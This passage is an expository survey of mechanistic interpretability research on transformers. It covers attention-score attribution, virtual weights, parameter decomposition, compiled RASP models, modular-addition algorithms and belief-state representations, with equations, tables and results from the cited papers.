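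Kamath and colleagues found a less expected mechanism when they studied how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found no clear sign that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour is right for a banana, and others do so when it is wrong. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to be involved in checking whether 18+5=23.

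Other methods look for the parts of the query and key that matter for attention, without using a general-purpose dictionary. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable parts. Attention is high when a query and a key line up within one of these parts.

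Query-key transcoders, which date from 2024, learn one dictionary for queries and another for keys. Rotating queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged, so training needs an extra term to stop the transcoders from learning an arbitrary rotation. They reproduce attention patterns accurately with fewer features than the best residual-stream SAEs for the same layers. A learned mask keeps only a few feature pairs. The research group OpenMOSS replaced both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse components. Neuronpedia can now draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the feature pairs behind each attention score.

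An attention score does not determine the attention weight by itself, because the softmax also takes into account the scores at other positions. A head may therefore attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores elsewhere, and Kamath and colleagues had to look for such effects by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they showed that heads found the right option through a feature for correct answers, and that moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. They could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

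## Reading the weights directly

An attribution graph holds for only one prompt. Because a model's weights are the same on every input, an explanation of them would also cover texts nobody has tried, including rare ones on which the model might misbehave. The raw matrices are hard to interpret because most of their entries refer to coordinates of the residual stream that have no fixed meaning. Researchers can avoid this problem by multiplying matrices together until the product no longer refers to those coordinates, or by splitting each matrix into simpler pieces.

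### Virtual weights and interference

Let each row of $W_{\text{write}}$ be the direction that one component writes to the residual stream, and each column of $W_{\text{read}}$ the direction that a later component reads. The virtual weights between them are the entries of

$$V=W_{\text{write}}\,W_{\text{read}}.$$

If the information passes through an attention head on the way, the product is $W_{\text{write}}W_{OV}W_{\text{read}}$.

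A large virtual weight can still be an accident. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The direct effects of tokens on logits fill a table of 16.8 million entries, but the embedding and unembedding that produce the table contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each entry independently, and making a useful entry large changes others too. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions had the same problem. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

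### A one-layer model written out in full

Their model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has no normalisation, so each path between nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept its error as a separate correction. This gives six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Product | Number |
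|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | $W_EW_U$ | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | $W_EW_{\text{enc}}$ | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Logit | $W_{\text{dec}}W_U$ | 16.8 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Logit | $W_EW_{OV}W_U$ | 83.9 million |
| Token or position, through a head | Feature | $W_EW_{OV}W_{\text{enc}}$ | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Attention score | $W_EW_{QK}W_E^{\top}$ | 104.9 million |

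Here $W_E$ also contains the 1,024 position vectors. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN", though none of its three paths ranks "E" first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because every path scores it fairly high. The largest direct weight from "IN" itself is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

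To sort useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. With $s=1$, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.0002 nats. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, about 130 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

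Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is missing. For a weight to a logit, removing it changes the loss on one prediction by

$$\Delta\ell=\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+\begin{cases}sw&\text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A positive weight always makes the first term negative, because it takes probability away from other tokens. Only the second term can offset this, and it never applies for "IN" and "utions", so the weight only does harm on the training text. This is direct evidence of interference in a trained transformer, and it doesn't depend on the transcoder, since both ends of the weight are tokens.

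Large virtual weights did not reliably help to interpret a feature. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which was helpful, but a feature for the endings of French words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, which was not.

Another feature was active on line breaks in blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive inputs came from token positions, but these were misleading because the position inputs through the direct path and through attention almost cancelled. Attention gave the feature similar inputs at line breaks and at other whitespace, and strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens kept it inactive on those tokens. Sorting by effectiveness brought those negative weights to the top.

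### Too many useful weights

Among 1,111 sampled weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Many weights have almost no effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size did much more damage. Removing 85% still leaves about 50 million weights, and cutting the total to roughly the original number of parameters made performance much worse.

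A better way of ranking the weights would probably not help much, because so many of them appear useful. In a sample of 7,765, about 48% were helpful on average, and tens of percent were helpful by a statistically clear margin. Counting only the clear cases still implies tens of millions of useful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and reaching 99% takes 45 million.

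Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. Suppose 500 tokens all raise the logits of the same 400 others by the same amount. Writing this rule token by token takes 200,000 weights, while using one intermediate feature for the whole group takes 900. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found units that make this model sparse. The test was also unusually favourable, because in a larger model normalisation would make the strength of each path depend on the input, and measuring helpfulness would take far more computation.

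### Splitting the matrices into pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for new units in the weights themselves. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), wrote a network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network, and trained them so that few mattered on any one input. Storing so many full-size components is impractical for a large model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used smaller pieces inside single matrices and tested which ones were needed for a given input by removing random amounts of the others. Its experiments mainly used toy models.

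In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a whole language model. VPD writes each matrix as

$$W=\sum_c v_c^{\top}u_c+\Delta,\qquad xW=\sum_c (x\cdot v_c)\,u_c+x\Delta.$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

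A second network predicts each piece's causal importance $g_c$ at every token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it). During training, VPD multiplies each piece by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, depending on $r_c$. Training is meant to keep the model's output the same for all values of $r_c$ while marking as few pieces as possible as important. A further penalty on frequently important pieces makes training more likely to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.

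A worthless decomposition could pass an easier test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once and checks the output. For example, it could have a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, with all the other pieces counted as unimportant there. This lookup table would reveal nothing about the model. VPD's test rules it out because the pieces would interfere with one another when several were present. The test also catches pairs of pieces that cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

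Testing only random values of $r_c$ is too lenient, because the average error can be small even when some combinations cause large errors. VPD therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the values that change the output most. An unrestricted search would be too strict. For example, if 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size, but a search that keeps only the positive ones can reach about 5. When testing a finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the same values across a whole batch of texts, so that the search finds systematic faults rather than accidents of one text.

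### Results on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding. VPD found about 10,000 pieces that the model uses at all, and processing an average token required 205 of them, or 2.1%.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of the original training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
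| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much of the model's ability the short description leaves out, even though the losses look close. The adversarial results are also weak. The output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful values, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every weight is zero. The requirement that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination therefore holds only against a short search.

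The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output. When the transcoders trained on that too, VPD lost its lead. What mattered then was whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders:

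| Method | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Unlike the original MLPs, the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD's consistency is better evidence for the method than its lead in the first comparison.

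### Attention functions spread over several heads

A piece of a query or key matrix covers all the heads in its layer. If $u^h_c$ is the part of a piece's output that belongs to head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation from rotary encoding, the attention score is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(x_i\cdot v_c)\,(x_j\cdot v_{c'})\;\Big[u^h_c\,R_{i-j}\,(u^h_{c'})^{\top}\Big].$$

The bracket is a fixed number for each head and distance, so researchers can read part of the mechanism without running a prompt.

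In the model's second layer, one head looks like a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But a single query piece and a single key piece, both important on nearly every token, together increase attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query pieces made almost no difference. The same query piece also combines with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks to make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Pieces span several heads by construction, so their presence in each head is only weak evidence that the heads share a function, but the ablation is good evidence that they do.

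Other functions are concentrated in fewer heads. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there", mostly in one head. This pairing is crude, since it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The researchers also traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search that kept as few pieces as possible found six, which together gave "her" a probability of 0.895. They form a simple explanation in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that "lost" calls for a pronoun. But when an optimiser set how much of the other pieces to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such interference kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The six pieces can therefore produce the answer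 on their own, but they are only part of how the model computes it.

### Rewriting the emoticons

If a piece has only one function, changing what it writes should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer's MLP that is important at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its reading direction and changed its writing direction to that of the unembedding vector for "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

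They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed general text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The decomposition helped LoRA too, since the training examples were places where the edited piece was important. The researchers had also chosen emoticons because the model has pieces devoted to them. The experiment shows that a person can make a predictable change by hand, but not that this beats training when examples are plentiful.

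### Pieces that are always on, and runs that disagree

VPD already takes a lot of compute and tuning at this size. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps decompose. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, and several settings needed careful tuning. It is an open question whether the method would give equally readable pieces in a model thousands of times larger.

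A more basic problem concerns circuits that are always active together. Suppose two pieces of a matrix have importance 1 on every input. Only their sum then affects the output, and

$$v_1^{\top}u_1+v_2^{\top}u_2=(v_1+v_2)^{\top}u_1+v_2^{\top}(u_2-u_1).$$

The right-hand side is a different pair of pieces with the same sum and the same importance, so VPD's training does not favor either pair. The query piece for recent tokens comes close to this case, since it is important on 97% of tokens. Any disposition that a model applies to almost everything it writes would also come close, and that may be what a safety researcher most wants to isolate.

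It is also unclear whether a network has one true set of mechanisms. One result suggests that VPD finds something definite. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more features when more were available. But separate runs of VPD found different pieces. The best matches between two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so the similarity of two whole pieces is the product of their similarities in these two directions, and whole pieces matched less well, at 0.28. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81, but those trained on the final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44.

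Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful to the same network. If so, a researcher could still use one to predict the effects of an edit, but could not call its pieces the mechanisms of the model. The low similarity could also mean that training did not reach the best decomposition, and the weak adversarial results make that a serious possibility.

Even a perfect decomposition would leave out the nonlinear steps. In an MLP, the pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ add up to the inputs of 3,072 neurons, and each piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ reads a combination of all the neurons' activations. The graphs built from VPD show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. A preliminary measurement suggests that most pairs of pieces rarely drive the same neurons at the same time. It is still unexplained how pieces combine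 when they do share neurons.

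## Predicting the internals from the architecture and the task

Dictionary learning, circuit tracing and weight decomposition all start from a trained model and try to infer how it works. Researchers can also use the architecture and the task to predict what a solution should look like, then check the model's internals. Predicting first makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but it requires an exact description of the task.

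### Transformers written by hand

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. A program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their positions. Some operations pair positions with one another, like attention, and others transform the value at each position, like an MLP (*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, 2024). In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner and colleagues presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard decoder-only transformer.

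The following program computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line becomes a neuron that writes 1 to a new coordinate of the residual stream if the token is "x". The other two lines become an attention head. Its QK matrix is zero, so all scores are equal and the softmax spreads attention evenly over the positions so far. Its OV matrix copies the "is x" coordinate into another coordinate reserved for the answer.

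| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | c |
| Written by the MLP | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Written by the head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so a literal translation needs two layers, with the first layer's head and the second layer's MLP unused. A person would notice that the embedding already records which tokens are "x" and use a single head.

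Such models come with a known explanation, so researchers can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists a collection of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with compiled models. It also reports that compiled models differ from trained ones in that they use all-or-nothing attention, have much wider residual streams, and often have more layers than they need. Training doesn't force a model to keep each variable in its own coordinate, so a trained model can save space through superposition. Success on a compiled model therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on a trained one, though failure is a reason to doubt the tool.

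A RASP program gives an upper bound on the heads and layers a task needs, but a trained model may solve the task differently. Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with models trained on the same tasks and found that the attention patterns agreed to varying degrees. For reversing a string, they matched only partially.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Expressivity theory shows what a transformer cannot do under any setting of its weights. A transformer with 12 layers performs the same number of steps in sequence whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits can do everything such a transformer can, if the precision of its numbers grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of gates, and each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

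Complexity theorists believe that these circuits cannot track five objects through arbitrarily many reshufflings. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can either. This is consistent with the associative method, which at any fixed depth can handle sequences only up to some maximum length.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because the model reads its own tokens and the number of sequential steps grows with the text. After each reshuffling, it can write down the current order, so the next step only combines that order with one more reshuffling. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with minor changes to its normalisation can do any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input's length. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve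 in polynomial time.

On a long enough problem of this kind, part of the computation must therefore pass through the written text. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean to a reader. Like the one-layer limit on induction, these results concern what happens as problems get longer, and they rule out little for a large model on a short prompt.

### Modular addition

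Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report the best-known match between a formula and a trained transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer model with four heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

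The model places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a sum past 113 wraps round by itself. To add angles, the model can use the identities

$$\begin{aligned}\cos w_k(a+b)&=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb,\\ \sin w_k(a+b)&=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb.\end{aligned}$$

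The embedding provides the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$, and the attention layer and MLP multiply them. The output weights combine the results with the sine and cosine of every candidate answer $c$, which gives

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, but a single frequency would separate that answer poorly from some wrong ones. For example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 at frequency 14. Its cosines at the other four frequencies are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so with equal weights its five cosines sum to 1.40, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

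The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits and also fits the intermediate steps. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the neurons' activations along these directions closely follow the identities. For frequency 14, the activation along the cosine direction is approximately $44.6\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-43.6\sin w_ka\sin w_kb$, where the identity requires equal coefficients.

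Nanda and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the model depends on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

Few explanations of a transformer are this complete. But Nanda and colleagues found the circles by inspecting the trained weights, and nothing in the task or the architecture determines that the model will use frequency 14 rather than frequency 15.

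### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the architecture leads the model to learn a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the "clock". Using addition modulo 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant.

With constant attention, a head can only add the two embeddings, and for numbers on a circle

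$$\cos wa+\cos wb=2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

The sines add up in the same way. The sum therefore points along the angle halfway between the two numbers, and its length depends on how far apart they are. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their sum points to 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the correct answer to 8+6. ReLU neurons can double the angle because they can compute absolute values, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza, because it works inside the circle rather than on its edge. The two methods give different logits:

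$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor predicts a weakness when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their vectors cancel out. On a clock face, the vectors for 1 and 7 add up to zero, as do those for 2 and 8, although the correct answers are 8 and 10.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention model to one of its circles. The pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75.4%. Accuracy with a single circle was only 32.8%, because pairs of inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle nearly cancelled. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

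They then trained models with mixtures of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the models switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider models switched at a higher share. The equations explain much of this, since constant attention removes one way of multiplying the inputs, so any circular solution must include the extra factor.

They do not explain why a model uses circles. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for models with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the algorithms these models used.

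Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both implement an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In the network, each neuron narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the correct answer is the number that the sets for different frequencies have in common.

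This more abstract account predicts how many frequencies a network learns, though still not which ones. If each neuron uses one frequency and the frequencies are random, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the theorem, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give the correct answer a lead of at least 10% of the largest possible logit, with a probability of at least one half. A modulus a thousand times larger needs ten. In trained networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically.

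### Why training finds these solutions, and when

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover a circular representation of modular addition just because one exists. Earlier theories of training often assumed that waves were the right description of the weights, whereas this paper tries to derive the waves from the largest terms in the gradient, which depend on the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequency as a lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on their strengths and phases in the random starting weights. In principle, one could therefore predict the frequencies from those weights, but not from the task and architecture alone.

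Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to study the delay before grokking. They measured the loss using only the five final frequencies, and separately the training loss without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised the training pairs. The circular mechanism then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, with no visible effect on test accuracy. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. These measurements require knowing the final mechanism, and the researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Researchers do have such a prediction for induction heads.

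Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a more general approach. It studies models in which many different weights compute the same function, as with $W_V$ and $W_O$ in an attention head. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's loss grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A low coefficient means that many nearby weights do almost as well as the solution. For a single weight $w$, the coefficient is 1/2 if the loss is $w^2$ and 1/4 if it is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero.

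After $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smaller value of

$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 50 higher. The simple one wins until $0.01\,n$ exceeds $50\log n$, at about 55,000 examples, and then the preference switches. The theory can therefore account for abrupt changes without any abrupt change in the data.

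In 2024 Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The stages corresponded to changes in what the model had learned, first pairs of tokens, then longer sequences, then induction heads. Such estimates help researchers find moments in training worth investigating, and Barez and colleagues treat this work as a separate research direction called developmental interpretability. But the coefficient is a single number that does not identify the new structure, and the researchers measured the stages without predicting them in advance. In addition, the formula describes Bayesian learning, and it is uncertain how well it applies to gradient descent.

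### Explanations as short proofs

A formula that explains 95% of the variance may still miss something important. On modular addition, researchers can check by running the model on all 12,769 inputs, but this isn't possible for most tasks. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore used explanations to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level. Running the model on every input also proves this, but the proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

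"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a one-layer attention-only transformer that outputs the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. Suppose the explanation is that a head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Ignoring position, a proof then needs to check only two tables of 4,096 entries each, one containing every attention score and the other every effect on the logits.

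For example, if the largest number's score is always at least 4 above the others, it gets at least 94.8% of the attention. If copying it puts its own logit at least 5 above any other, and copying any other number lowers that lead by at most 20, the final lead is at least 0.948 × 5 − 0.052 × 20, or about 3.7. The model therefore answers correctly on every input that meets these conditions, and we can prove this without running it.

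More understanding did lead to shorter proofs, and Gross and colleagues found that they could use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was. However, they could not much shorten the part of the proof about the OV matrix. The main obstacle was errors with no known structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, like the 20 in the example, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Over many components, these worst cases add up until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, but these would not be guarantees. They had not tried the method on models with MLPs or normalisation.

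### Belief states

Modular addition has one correct answer for each input, but in next-token prediction the source of the text is usually uncertain. The theory of optimal prediction describes what a model must track. Suppose a source has three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.15. It then outputs the new state's token with probability 0.6 or one of the other two tokens, each with probability 0.2. This is a version of a process called Mess3.

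An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than to keep a probability for each state, called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the row vector of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other one while outputting token $x$, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

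| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| a, a | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| a, b | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) computed this shape from the source alone. They then trained a transformer on the source's output and used linear regression to look for the shape in the 64-dimensional residual stream, where they found it in a two-dimensional plane. To check that the regression hadn't produced the shape by chance, they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The shape disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which text.

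Their other experiment better distinguishes belief states from next-token predictions. The source outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is random whether the first is 0 or 1, but the model still has to remember the first bit to predict the third. If the model represented only its next prediction, its representations after a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 would be the same. In the trained model, distances between representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The belief-state geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

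Another researcher had set a transformer's weights by hand to solve this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the match was not logically necessary. Optimal prediction determines what information a model must keep, but training happened to store it in a form that regression can find. Shai and colleagues also did not show how the model updates its beliefs.

### Adding the architecture to the theory

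A belief must be updated one step at a time, whereas a single attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out that an attention head can instead start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier token. In Mess3, if $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's correction is multiplied by $1-3x$ at every step. At $x=0.15$, the attention to a token should therefore be multiplied by 0.55 at every step, whatever the tokens are.

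The trained models closely matched this prediction, as well as the predictions for the head's output vectors and most of the embeddings. After the attention layer, the residual stream contained the distorted fractal that separate corrections produce. The MLP then transformed it into the correct fractal, but the theory does not yet describe how.

The theory also predicts when one head is not enough. If $x$ is above 1/3, $1-3x$ is negative, so corrections should alternate in sign from one token to the next. Softmax weights can't be negative, so the model needs a second head with an opposite output. As predicted, models with one head performed worse, and in models with two, the heads split the positive and negative corrections between them. The result is strong because the researchers derived the number of heads from the source and the softmax before looking at the weights.

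A transformer can represent its beliefs about several independent sources jointly or separately. Five sources with three states each have 243 joint states, so joint beliefs take 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs take two dimensions per source, or ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five such sources. Eleven dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations. The theory had predicted 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones.

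Even when noise prevented perfect separation of the sources, the models compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded them only later, which improved their predictions. Recurrent networks, which have no attention, behaved similarly but less consistently, so the tendency is probably not specific to transformers.

### From known sources to natural language

The predictions about modular addition and belief states succeeded on small models, with tasks that the researchers could specify in full. Nobody can specify the process that generates English, and even if someone could, its belief states would have more dimensions than any residual stream. A model would therefore have to compress them, and the theory does not yet describe how. According to *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), knowing the ideal predictor is also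 not enough to predict behaviour on new sequences, and the paper uses the architecture to form hypotheses about generalisation.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) ran a partial test by adding a known source to ordinary text. Jerpelea generated the text with Gemma-2-2B while steering the model along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active direction switched at random between neighbours. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction rather than from learning how directions follow one another.

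The arrangement of the eight directions is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only text before the first switch so that traces of a neighbour could not create a circle. A circle in the correct order fitted these averages better than one in any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but this was not true of the control. The circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages, so it was real but not the main pattern. This suggests that the circle of weekdays in language models could also come from how the days follow one another in text.

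Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without first planting any. He grouped SAE features and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. To count as a belief, a position inside the shape had to predict the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

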